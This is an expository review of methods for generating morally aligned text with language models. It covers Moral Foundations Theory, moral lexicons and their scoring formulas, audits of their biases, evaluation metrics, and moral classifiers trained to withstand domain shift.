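# Generating morally aligned text with language models, and the use of domain-specific moral lexicons

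## What morally aligned text is and how a system produces it

Morally aligned text generation is the attempt to make a language model write text that fits a moral standard. A system that does this combines a generator, which is the language model, with a moral scorer, which can be a human annotator, a trained classifier or a moral lexicon. A lexicon is a cheaper option that lists words under one or more moral categories, sometimes with numerical weights. A general lexicon covers text of any kind, while a domain lexicon covers one topic, genre, community or period. Builders adapt lexicons to a domain because the moral meaning of words changes between fields. For example, "clean" can mean free of sin in a sermon and low in emissions in a report on energy. It is harder to tell whether an adapted lexicon improves the generated text or only changes its vocabulary, and the answer depends on what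 the text is for.

### Three aims under one name

Researchers use "moral alignment" to mean three different things. One is that the text should recommend or depict morally acceptable actions. Another is that the text should express a chosen moral value. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets a user choose a topic, a stance and a set of moral values to stress. One of its two arguments against globalization focused on fading traditions and weakened nation-states, and the other on gender inequality and harm to indigenous peoples.

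The remaining aim is fidelity to a source's moral framing, which is the way a text presents its subject as right or wrong through emphasis and word choice. A summary or paraphrase can lose this framing even when all its facts are correct. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) gives the example of a news article that quotes NGOs harshly condemning a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but doesn't convey the condemnation.

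A text can easily meet one of these aims and fail another. "Tell the police your brother was at home that night; family comes first" expresses loyalty, but it recommends a lie if the brother was out. "Hand the wallet in at the station" is good advice, but it doesn't help a user who asked for an appeal to loyalty. The bland sentence about the NGOs recommends nothing objectionable, but it isn't faithful to its source. A summary that keeps every charged word of a speech demanding the expulsion of a minority is faithful, but it also repeats the speech's demand.

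Moral vocabulary also does not guarantee moral merit. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) quotes the physician and cereal maker John Harvey Kellogg, who promised parents healthy and brilliant children if they would comply with "every requirement of health, purity, morality, and the laws of nature". Kellogg also warned that lustful thoughts destroy the body and ruin the soul. A scorer that counted virtue words would rate such prose highly, even though its medical claims are false. Kellogg is an extreme case but probably not a unique one. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of psychology and neuroscience research, links firm moral conviction to intolerance and punitive action as well as to benevolent collective action. This is some reason to expect moral language in harmful texts too.

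### How a model writes, and where a moral score can enter

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a number zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The system picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text.

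The most direct way to use a moral score in text generation is to adjust the probabilities of the candidate next words. Suppose the text so far is "She found the wallet and", and the only possible next words are "kept" with probability 0.50, "returned" with 0.30 and "opened" with 0.20. Suppose also that a lexicon gives "kept" a score of −1, "returned" +1 and "opened" 0. If the system multiplies each probability by exp(score) and rescales the results to add up to one, "returned" rises to 0.68 and "kept" falls to 0.15. Scoring single words is unreliable, however, because the sentence may continue "returned to the bar to spend the cash". A system can instead generate several complete passages and keep the one that scores best, which is called re-ranking.

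The prompt is a second way to influence the output, because the probability of each token depends on the text before it. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes giving models a persona description before the user's questions. Liscio and colleagues gave theirs a list of morally charged words to preserve. With this method, the scorer is applied before generation starts, and the model may not follow the instruction.

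A score can also serve as a reward during training. The developer has the model generate texts, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring texts become more probable. After training, the model runs without the scorer, but it retains any errors the scorer introduced.

Finally, a developer can change the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and producing the probabilities. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, estimated a direction in these states for each of several moral values and added a multiple of it while the model ran. This shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as intended. But those answers are ratings on a scale, so the shift is only indirect evidence about how the method would affect essays or stories.

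### Moral Foundations Theory

All four routes need a scorer, and most scorers in this field take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph formulated in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory's four claims: part of morality is innate, culture then shapes it, moral judgements come mostly as quick intuitions, and there are several moral principles, which can conflict. Each of the theory's five foundations pairs a virtue with a vice, and its proponents trace each pair to a problem that human ancestors had to solve.

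| Foundation (virtue / vice) | Ancestral problem | Typical virtues |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | Protecting children | Kindness |
| Fairness / cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty / betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
| Authority / subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | Obedience, deference |
| Sanctity / degradation | Avoiding communicable disease | Chastity, piety, cleanliness |

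Sanctity is also called purity, and Haidt later proposed another pair, liberty and oppression. Psychologists group care and fairness as individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding.

A single score from bad to good may be enough for the conduct aim, but it can't be used to request the same case argued once from fairness and once from authority, or to detect that a summary has turned a complaint about betrayal into one about harm. Moral foundations theory makes these distinctions, and it comes with questionnaires, lexicons and collections of labelled text. Developers can also use it to measure which foundations a generator relies on before any steering. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different foundations from one another and from a nationally representative human sample, and that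 the differences grew with the models' capability.

The theory describes what people moralize. It does not tell anyone what is right, and a high authority score is no reason to obey.

The most persistent critics of moral foundations theory hold that its five foundations share one basis, perceived harm. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people condemn an act to the extent that it breaks a norm, arouses negative feeling and, above all, seems harmful, where harm means that an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. On this view, the foundations are labels for kinds of values, much as genres are labels for kinds of music, and don't correspond to separate mental mechanisms. Purity is the foundation most vulnerable to criticism. Gray and colleagues reviewed the psychological literature and found about nine understandings of the term, from respecting God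 to not eating gross things.

Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto had answered an earlier round of this criticism on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They said the theory claims only that evolution has prepared people to moralize certain kinds of concern, and that the critics had tested a caricature of it in which five isolated modules each return a yes or a no. They also faulted the tests for using samples of 79 to 111 people and counting political moderates as conservatives. They conceded that judgements of harm are more common than other moral judgements, certainly in Western cultures, but fairly asked why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places if everyone cares only about harm. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) has since offered an answer based on harm. Across twelve studies, people's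 assumptions about who is especially vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the foundations did.

Yu and colleagues side with the pluralists because the 14 models they examined represent the five moral foundations along separable directions. That conclusion seems too strong. They derived the directions from scenarios already sorted by foundation, so the finding shows that language carries enough information to recover the labels, but not that human judgement has five sources.

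A builder does not have to settle the dispute, since categories can be useful for labelling text whatever causes the judgements. But two points from it apply to word lists. A purity list will mix religion, sex and hygiene, so a high score may mean any of them. The harm account also bases moral judgement on who does what to whom, which a list of single words cannot represent. Schein and Gray open with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn the man at once, although "gish" is an invented word that no lexicon contains.

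The other main objection is that the theory may not hold across cultures. Support for it comes largely from questionnaires, which researchers use to check whether people's answers cluster into the five groups the theory predicts. Zangari and colleagues view the evidence favourably and cite a 2011 study that found the five clusters across cultures, with different emphases. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of the Dutch translations, reports more mixed evidence. One team could not reproduce the five clusters across 27 countries, another found them stable inside and outside the West, and even studies that favour the five-part model tend to report that it fits the data poorly.

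Proponents have responded by revising the questionnaire. The second version splits fairness into equality and proportionality and draws on data from 25 populations, though PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) notes that it covers only people educated enough to complete a survey online. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports cultural differences in the revised work, with the foundations forming two separate networks in the United States but only one in Morocco, and Western populations endorsing purity and loyalty least. Independent checks are still scarce. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) used data from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana because so few studies had tested the structure in such countries. A lexicon based on American raters may therefore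 misplace words for readers elsewhere, which is a reason to adapt it to the readers' culture, whatever the topic.

### How little of the early research concerned generation

*Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveys 92 papers on morality in language processing, found by searching three databases in January 2023 and following up references. Forty-nine of the papers build on Moral Foundations Theory, and 61 do not define their moral terms. Twenty-four predict moral values from text. The survey lists one paper, *The Moral Debater*, under "Generation of Moral Text".

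The count is a little low. The survey lists four papers under alignment, including one on aligning generative models with human values, and lists a corpus for understanding and generating moral stories under data sets. Even a generous recount would find only about six papers, and the search predates most work on chat models.

Vida and colleagues also raise a problem for the conduct aim. Many of the systems they reviewed are trained on records of what people approve of and then used to judge new cases. An act isn't right just because many people think it is, so these systems measure agreement with their annotators, and their builders still have to defend the moral standard on other grounds.

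The one paper filed under generation has little to do with next-word probabilities. Alshomary and colleagues retrieved sentences on the topic from an index of 400 million news articles, used a classifier to tag each sentence with moral foundations, and discarded those that expressed no foundation or one the user had not asked for. Project Debater, IBM's argumentation system, then arranged and rephrased the remaining sentences. The team used a lexicon to label the classifier's training data. They started with Reddit arguments already annotated with the aspects each one raises, such as respect or obedience in a debate on school uniforms, and converted these aspects into foundations using a lexicon that links foundations to Wikipedia concepts. When two of the authors checked 100 of these labels, both accepted 44 and at least one accepted 77. In the user study, three liberals and three conservatives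 ranked the finished arguments, and the morally framed ones tended to be more effective when they challenged the reader's own stance. With six participants, the study gives only a hint that framing affects readers, and it does not isolate what the lexicon contributed.

### Measuring a scorer

Four measures recur in work on moral scorers, and one example can illustrate them all. Human annotators mark four of ten passages as expressing care. A scorer gives these four 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives the other six 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If it flags every passage that scores 0.5 or more, it flags five, three of them correctly.

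- Precision is the share of flagged passages that deserve the flag: 3/5 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of care passages that the scorer finds: 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It is high only when both are.
- AUC, the area under the curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen care passage scores higher than a randomly chosen other passage. Of the 24 possible pairs the scorer ranks 20 correctly, so AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5.

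A scorer that flagged all ten passages would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57. That F1 can look respectable even though the scorer doesn't distinguish between passages, so it is better to read precision and recall separately. AUC also needs careful reading, because Yu and colleagues count a foundation as separable in a model when its AUC is above 0.55, which is not far above chance.

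The trade-off appears in tests that Alshomary and colleagues ran on 220 hand-labelled arguments. A classifier trained on tweets reached a precision of 0.74 on care but a recall of only 0.38, for an F1 of 0.50. It was usually right when it labelled an argument as care, but it missed most of the arguments that belonged there. Their own classifier was more balanced, with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.56. The baseline that counted words from a moral lexicon erred the other way and usually assigned all the foundations to an argument. It returned all five for a passage on Christianity, hope and helping the poor, which the annotators had marked as care.

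## Scoring text with a general moral lexicon

According to Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, counting words from a lexicon is the most popular automatic way to detect moral foundations. The baseline in Alshomary and colleagues' tests used this method. It works only as well as the lexicon, and the main lexicons differ a good deal.

### How researchers built the main lexicons

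The psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009. *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2021) describes how the three made it. They listed prototypical words for the virtue and the vice of each foundation, added synonyms, antonyms and related terms, and then removed whatever didn't belong. The dictionary has 324 entries, about half of which are stems with a wildcard, so abuse* matches "abuse", "abused" and "abuser". Stems also match unintended words. When Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2019) expanded them into full words in *MoralStrength*, caste* produced "caster sugar" and church* produced "Churchill".

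Ten years later, Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released MFD 2.0, with about 2,100 words. They again started from prototypical words, but used word embeddings to find more. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector, computed from the contexts it appears in, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The team searched for words with vectors near those of the prototypes and decided by hand which to keep. To validate the longer lists, they recruited more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to write essays on the moral categories, according to Provalis Research (2025).

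In both versions a word is either in a category or out of it. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), published in 2021, gives each word a probability instead, and takes it from ordinary readers. Its makers recruited 854 people online, gave them news articles and a foundation to look for, and asked them to highlight the parts that expressed it. The weight of a word w for a foundation f is then

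p_f(w) = times annotators looking for f highlighted w / times they saw w

"Suffer" has a care weight of 0.32 because annotators looking for care highlighted it 32% of the times they saw it. According to Cultural Cartography's *emfd_norms*, each of the 3,270 words in the lexicon has five such probabilities and five sentiment values. The sentiment values are the average tone of the highlighted passages that contained the word, and indicate whether the word leans toward the virtue or the vice.

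This method records how people read words in context, but a general lexicon built from one kind of text can also reflect what that text was about. Most of the 1,010 news articles were about politics, and many appeared around the 2016 US election. That is probably why the sanctity words include "swamp" and "rigged" alongside "sacred" and "infections".

To measure how strongly a word expresses a value, Araque and colleagues expanded the MFD to about 1,000 lemmas (dictionary forms) using WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. At least five crowd workers then rated each lemma from 1 to 9, where 1 is closest to the vice, 5 is neutral and 9 is closest to the virtue. Agreement between raters was moderate to good for most foundations but poor for fairness, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on fairness rose to 0.34 after the team removed five raters who had scored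 words inconsistently, for example by giving the same score to opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest".

| Lexicon | Size | Source of the judgement | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFD (2009) | 324 words and stems | Its authors | venerat* → authority, virtue |
| MFD 2.0 (2019) | About 2,100 words | Embedding search, then its authors | "father" → authority |
| eMFD (2021) | 3,270 words | Readers highlighting news articles | "suffer" → care 0.32, with nine other values |
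| MoralStrength (2019) | About 1,000 lemmas | Crowd ratings from 1 to 9 | "care" → care 8.8 |

The MoralStrength entry comes from the lexicon's software page on PyPI, *A package to predict the Moral Foundations for a tweet or text*. The software returns −1, meaning "no entry", for the four foundations under which "care" doesn't appear. A program that averaged in the −1 as a rating would get a meaningless result.

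Zangari and colleagues list another general lexicon, LibertyMFD, which extends MoralStrength to liberty. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, by Malik, Youk and colleagues, also presents a general lexicon, applying crowd annotation to a rival theory that explains morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation.

The lexicons overlap little, even though most of them are meant to measure the same five moral foundations. Nguyen and colleagues found that the MFD and MFD 2.0 share 281 words, less than half of the 591 in a version of the MFD that spells out its stems as full words. Of the words in the eMFD, 89.5% appear in neither list. Switching lexicons can therefore change a study's result. The MFD was first used in published work to show that liberal and conservative sermons differ in their moral language, but a later series of replications only partly supported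 this. Wang and Inbar report that the link between ideology and moral language varied with the dictionary, and warn that word counts become unreliable when the listed words are rare.

### Three formulas and one sentence

The simplest score is the share of a text's words that the lexicon lists under a foundation. For a text d with n words, of which m_f are on the list for foundation f, the count score is

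C_f(d) = m_f / n

A lexicon with weights allows a weighted mean. Let M be the set of words in d that have an entry, and |M| their number, counting repeats:

W_f(d) = (1 / |M|) × Σ p_f(w), summed over the words w in M

This is how the eMFD scores a document. MoralStrength's averaging function does the same with ratings in place of probabilities.

The remaining method compares vectors. It averages the vectors of all the words in the text to get c_d, averages those of the words on the list to get c_f, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

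S_f(d) = (c_d · c_f) / (‖c_d‖ ‖c_f‖)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A text can score high without containing any listed word if its words are used in similar ways to the listed ones. Researchers often use a short list of seed words. Nguyen and colleagues represent care with eight words: kindness, compassion, nurture, empathy, suffer, cruel, hurt and harm.

The table below uses the sentence "The clinic offers harm reduction and does not punish patients who relapse" as an example. Harm reduction is a public-health term for measures that limit the damage from drug use without insisting that people stop. Seven of the sentence's twelve words carry most of its content. The list membership in the table is real and uses the eight care seeds. The weights and vectors are invented for illustration, although the eMFD does include "punishments" among its care words. In the example, only "harm" and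 "punish" have weights, and each vector has two numbers, while real ones have hundreds.

| Word | On the care list | Care weight (invented) | Vector (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | No | None | (0.2, 0.9) |
| offers | No | None | (0.1, 0.1) |
| harm | Yes | 0.40 | (0.9, 0.2) |
| reduction | No | None | (0.1, 0.3) |
| punish | No | 0.25 | (0.8, 0.0) |
| patients | No | None | (0.4, 0.9) |
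| relapse | No | None | (0.5, 0.6) |

One of the twelve words is on the list, so the count score is 1/12, or about 0.083. The weighted mean is (0.40 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.325. For the embedding score, the seven vectors average to (0.43, 0.43). If the care list's vectors average to (0.8, 0.2), also an invented figure, the cosine between the two averages is 0.43 / (0.61 × 0.82), or about 0.86.

The three numbers are on different scales, so 0.083 and 0.86 are not comparable. A score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other texts calculated with the same formula and lexicon.

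### "Harm reduction" and "does not punish"

All three scores correctly associate the sentence with care, but they rely on the words "harm" and "punish", even though the clinic is reducing harm and refraining from punishment. This matters when the scorer has to tell virtue from vice. Four of the eight seeds are virtues and four are vices. If each listed virtue counts as +1 and each listed vice as −1, the clinic sentence scores −0.083, on the side of harm. MoralStrength would very likely make the same mistake, since raters who put "care" at 8.8 almost certainly put "harm" near the bottom of the scale.

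The phrase "harm reduction" is scored wrongly because "reduction", the word that reverses "harm", has no moral weight of its own. An extra entry for the phrase cannot fix this in the eMFD's present format, which holds only single words. "Does not punish" is scored wrongly because "not" has no entry either. The sentence "The clinic offers no harm reduction and does punish patients who relapse" describes a clinic that does the opposite, but it has the same twelve-word length and the same seven content words as the original. It therefore gets the same count score, weighted mean and cosine, and a generator guided by any of these scores would not favor one sentence over the other.

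A builder can add a rule that reverses the sign of a listed word's score after "not", but each such rule fixes some sentences and breaks others. This one would correct the score of "not punish" but not of "harm reduction", and it would misread "does not just punish patients".

Averaging can also make a morally charged text look neutral. Suppose "harm" had a MoralStrength rating of 1.2 (an invented figure). A text whose only listed words were "care" and "harm" would then average (8.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 5.0, the neutral point. Araque and colleagues partly avoid this by also recording the median, maximum and standard deviation of a text's ratings, since a large standard deviation shows that the text contains words from both extremes.

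Embeddings offer a way to build direction into the score. Kirgis, who used eMFD words to score the justifications that language models gave for their answers, subtracted the average vector of each foundation's vice words from that of its virtue words:

A_f = V_f⁺ − V_f⁻

The result is an axis from vice to virtue, and the cosine between a word and this axis shows which end the word leans toward. The final measure loses this direction because it squares each word's distance from a baseline before averaging. Strong vice words and strong virtue words both raise it, so it measures how moralized a justification is. That was a sensible choice for Kirgis's purpose, but someone building a system to generate kinder, less cruel text would have to keep the sign that squaring removes.

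Even with the sign, the axis may be weak because opposites, such as fairness and cheating, tend to appear in the same contexts. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) examined this with vectors for whole tweets. Off-the-shelf vectors did not meaningfully separate the moral values. Training on human moral labels separated virtues from vices overall, but opposing pairs such as fairness and cheating stayed notably similar. An axis applied word by word also cannot account for how "not" changes the meaning of other words.

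### An audit of three dictionaries

Nguyen and colleagues tested the MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD on 6,800 posts about family from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They first compared the number of dictionary words in each post with the post's length. The correlation was 0.59 for the MFD, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD (1 is a perfect correlation). The eMFD's correlation is presumably so high because the list includes many everyday words, such as "objects" and "wing". A system that picked the candidate text with the highest raw eMFD count would in effect pick the longest one.

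Dividing by length removed these strong correlations, which justifies the step, but it doesn't make the individual matches meaningful. In one post of about 140 words, the writer describes giving up on a sister with a drug addiction who "refuses to let anyone help her". MFD 2.0 lists "refuse" under authority, and this one match was enough to label the post as concerned with authority.

The weighted mean ignores the length of a text because it divides only by the number of matched words. A 1,200-word report on the clinic whose only weighted words were "harm" and "punish" would score 0.325, the same as the twelve-word sentence, while its count score would fall to 1/1,200. Neither result is obviously right, so a builder has to decide whether the score should measure how much of a text is moral or what kind of morality its moral words express.

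The audit also found family stereotypes in MFD 2.0. The lexicon links "father" to authority and "mother" to care, and posts containing "father" scored higher on authority, while those containing "mother" scored higher on care. Some of that gap could be real, if people write about mothers in more caring terms. But when Nguyen and colleagues scored the same posts with Mformer, the classifier they had trained on human labels, they found no significant difference between the two groups. Mformer is imperfect, and they had an interest in recommending their own tool, but the lexicon is the more likely cause of the gap. This is a serious defect for generation, because adding a father could raise a story's authority score regardless of what he does.

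### Do moral words reveal moral concerns?

Much research with these lexicons assumes that people who use loyalty words care about loyalty. Kennedy and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to predict 2,691 people's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from their 107,798 Facebook status updates. The table gives the percentage of the variation in scores that each method explained on posts held back from training. BERT, a language model whose word vectors take context into account, used all of a person's words, moral or not.

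| Measure | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD, word count | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| MFD 2.0, word count | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| MFD 2.0, embedding similarity | 3.0 | −0.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| BERT, all words | 8.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.9 |

Purity words predicted purity concerns somewhat, but fairness words barely predicted fairness concerns, and the negative figure means the method did worse than guessing the average for everyone. The longer word list predicted better than the shorter one throughout. BERT did better than both on every foundation, so people's moral concerns show more in the rest of their language than in their explicitly moral words. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of nearly the same sample, found that virtue words went with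 stronger concern for care and purity, while vice words went with weaker concern for authority.

Some of the contrast between fairness and purity may come from the questionnaire. Its fairness items are less consistent with each other than its purity items (0.64 against 0.87 on a standard measure), and a noisier score is harder to predict. Religion may also make purity easier to predict. Most participants who reported a religious identity were Christian, and the sanctity words in MFD 2.0 include "catholic" and "nunnery", so the list may be detecting churchgoers.

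The study found only a weak link between writers' vocabulary and their values, which undercuts the inference that text with more fairness words comes from a fairer point of view. If that inference barely holds for people, there is little reason to assume it holds for a generator that someone has pushed toward fairness words. The weak link doesn't prove that a lexicon misjudges the text itself, since someone can care deeply about fairness and post mostly about other subjects.

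### What speaks for lexicons

Despite this record, people still use general moral lexicons, partly because every score can be traced to particular words. When the clinic sentence is scored as harmful, the matches show that the word "harm" is responsible. Nguyen and colleagues could find the "father" and "mother" problem by reading a list of the most frequent matches. Finding the same bias in a neural classifier takes a designed experiment, and the person running it has to suspect the bias first.

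Lexicons also need very little computation. Scoring a text takes a table lookup for each word and a division, with no training or specialized hardware. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634 Million Article Historical Backfile* describes eMFD scores for 634 million news articles, which would be expensive to score with a large language model. Fast scoring is also useful in generation, where a system may have to score dozens of candidates for each passage.

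People can also edit moral lexicons by hand. bookdown's *Chapter 5 Dictionary methods* describes the usual file format, a key to the categories followed by one word per line. A hospital ethicist with no programming experience could remove "mother" from the care list by deleting a line. If the scoring program can match phrases, the ethicist could also add "harm reduction" as a virtue.

The main weakness of lexicons is accuracy. Araque and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect moral categories in tweets about Hurricane Sandy, after balancing the data so that guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50. A classifier using only counts of MFD words reached an average F1 of 0.602, and one using MoralStrength counts was only slightly better, at 0.605. A classifier using all the words in the tweets and no moral lexicon reached 0.799. Yet across the six sets of tweets they tested, combining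 all words with MoralStrength counts ranked best overall, so the lexicon did improve a model that also used the rest of the text.

A lexicon can also be used to filter text before people judge it. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) needed comments with moral content, which were too rare to collect by random sampling alone. They scored every comment by its embedding similarity to moral seed words and drew half of their sample from the top 5%. Trained annotators then labelled the whole sample. Mistakes by the word list used up some annotation time, but the annotators corrected them.

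## Choosing a moral classifier and checking it on new text

A moral classifier learns from passages that people have labelled. It scores each new passage as a whole, so it can distinguish "does punish" from "does not punish", which a word count cannot do. However, nobody can trace its scores to entries in a word list, and a classifier that works on tweets may fail on hospital leaflets. How much a failure matters depends on what the system uses the classifier for.

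### What an error costs

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to discard passages that degrade patients. Any degrading passage the classifier misses reaches the reader, whereas a false alarm usually just means calling the generator again. But if the false alarms cluster on one subject, such as addiction, the system can hardly write about it. When a filter instead selects passages to keep, false alarms are worse than misses. *The Moral Debater* kept sentences that expressed the requested values, so a miss lost only one sentence from a huge index, while a false alarm put an unwanted value into the argument.

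A classifier used to rank candidates needs no threshold, because only their order matters. If it scores everything about addiction 0.2 too low, it will still rank ten passages about addiction correctly. But picking the highest-scoring candidate also favors passages that the classifier has mistakenly scored too high. If one passage in fifty gets an undeserved top score, a batch of fifty will contain at least one such passage 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

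When the classifier's score is used as a training reward, training favors high-scoring text thousands of times, so a rare scoring error can become a frequent pattern in the generated text. If the classifier overrates passages that mention families, the generator will tend to mention them more often.

An evaluator's errors never reach a reader, but they can mislead the builder. Let r be the classifier's recall, a its false-alarm rate (the share of passages without the value that it flags anyway), and s the true share of passages that express the value. The share it flags is then

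flagged share = a + (r − a) × s

With a recall of r = 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of a = 0.1, a true rise from 20% to 40% is measured as a rise from 24% to 38%. These errors shrink a real difference, but a false-alarm rate that differs between two systems is worse because it can create a difference where none exists. A classifier that was used to rank or reward a system's outputs is therefore a poor evaluator of that system, since the selection favors texts that the classifier wrongly flags.

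### Classifiers trained on tweets, comments and news

Most moral classifiers are made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labelled examples. For *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit posts and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. They trained a separate model for each virtue and each vice because positive examples were scarce, with only 715 texts labelled with purity across the three collections, compared with 17,948 non-moral texts. On unseen posts from the same platforms, MoralBERT's average F1 was 11% to 32% higher than that of a lexicon, a classifier using word vectors, and GPT-4 prompted without examples.

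The Reddit annotators recorded only the moral foundation, so the team used VADER, a tool that rates the tone of a text, to decide between virtue and vice. Tone is an unreliable guide to that distinction, because an angry defence of a bullied child could easily be labelled harm rather than care.

Mformer, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used in their audit of the dictionaries, avoids this problem by ignoring the distinction. They merged about 87,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences, then fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for each of the five foundations. A text counted as positive if at least one annotator had marked it for that foundation. On unseen text from the same sources, AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.85 across the foundations. For the news sentences alone it was only 0.71 to 0.75, possibly because the team had made these by splitting up the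 articles highlighted for the eMFD.

Mformer scores whether a moral foundation is relevant to a text, so descriptions of torture and of a rescue can both score high on care. It is therefore unsuitable as the only reward for a system meant to write more kindly, as is the measure Kirgis used.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Mformer on four collections it had not seen. AUC was 0.81 to 0.86 on arguments from online debates, and between 0.75 (loyalty) and 0.95 (authority) on vignettes, which are one-sentence descriptions of someone violating a foundation. On two collections of moral rules of thumb, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. The team suspects that those two contain faulty labels. For example, Mformer labeled a rule advising people to "temper honesty with compassion" as care, but the annotators had not. Mformer was surely right about that rule, but a few such cases are not enough to show how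 much the labels contributed to the lower scores.

Nguyen and colleagues also used Mformer to repeat an earlier analysis of Reddit posts about family and marriage. The earlier analysis used MFD 2.0 and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent. With Mformer, only loyalty was prominent.

### Training a classifier to withstand domain shift

Domain shift is the difference between the text a scorer was built on and the text it is used on. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023) distinguish changes in wording and topics from changes in the mix of labels. For example, tweets about COVID-19 are mostly about care, while tweets about protests are often about fairness. A classifier whose training data are too narrow can do worse than a lexicon. A BERT classifier trained on COVID-19 tweets reached an F1 of 0.20 on a general Twitter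 collection, while the embedding score, which needs no training, reached 0.38 with the words of the MFD.

Their remedy, DAMF, uses adversarial domain training, which aims to make BERT's representation of a text reveal the text's moral content but not the collection it came from.

1. BERT turns each text into a vector, and an extra layer adjusts the vector slightly.
2. A moral classifier predicts ten labels, one for each virtue and vice, from the vector. Training reduces its errors in the usual way.
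3. A domain classifier predicts from the same vector which collection the text belongs to. Training reduces its errors too.
4. Each training step sends corrections back through the network. When the domain classifier's corrections reach BERT, the program reverses their sign. BERT's parameters therefore move in the direction that makes the collections harder to tell apart.
5. Two penalties limit the damage. One keeps the extra layer close to leaving the vector unchanged, and the other requires that the original BERT vector can still be reconstructed. Without them, BERT could defeat the domain classifier by erasing nearly everything.

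For BERT, the quantity to minimize is

L = L_moral − λ_D × L_domain + λ_rec × L_rec + λ_trans × L_trans

where each L is an error or penalty and each λ sets its weight. The minus sign expresses the reversal in step 4. Guo and colleagues left the domain classifier switched off for the first 15 of 60 passes through the data, so that BERT would learn the moral labels first, and then increased λ_D gradually. They also fed in unlabelled text from the target collection, which went only to the domain classifier. A builder who copies the method needs text from the new domain but no moral labels for it.

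If one collection is mostly about care, signs of care help the domain classifier recognize it, and the reversed corrections then push BERT to discard information the moral classifier needs. Guo and colleagues report that too strong an adversary does remove useful information.

To correct for the mix of labels, the training gave rare labels more weight. If one text in ten expresses loyalty, missing a loyalty text counts nine times as much as a false alarm. When trained on news and tested on tweets by members of Congress, plain BERT scored an F1 of 0.14. Adversarial training raised it to 0.21, and the weighting raised it to 0.33. The full system beat plain BERT in all 28 combinations of training and test data, though its F1 on news never exceeded 0.21.

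The weighting can produce many false positives, which the averages don't show. In one test on 370 congressional tweets, DAMF found 35 of the 36 that expressed authority (97%), but its precision was 0.12. It must have flagged about 290 tweets to find those 35, which would make it almost useless as a filter.

Preniqi and colleagues added the same kind of adversary to MoralBERT, which improved its predictions on unfamiliar platforms, but only to about the level of GPT-4 prompted without examples. ME2-BERT instead uses the events and emotions in a text to bring different domains into a shared vector space, according to Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*.

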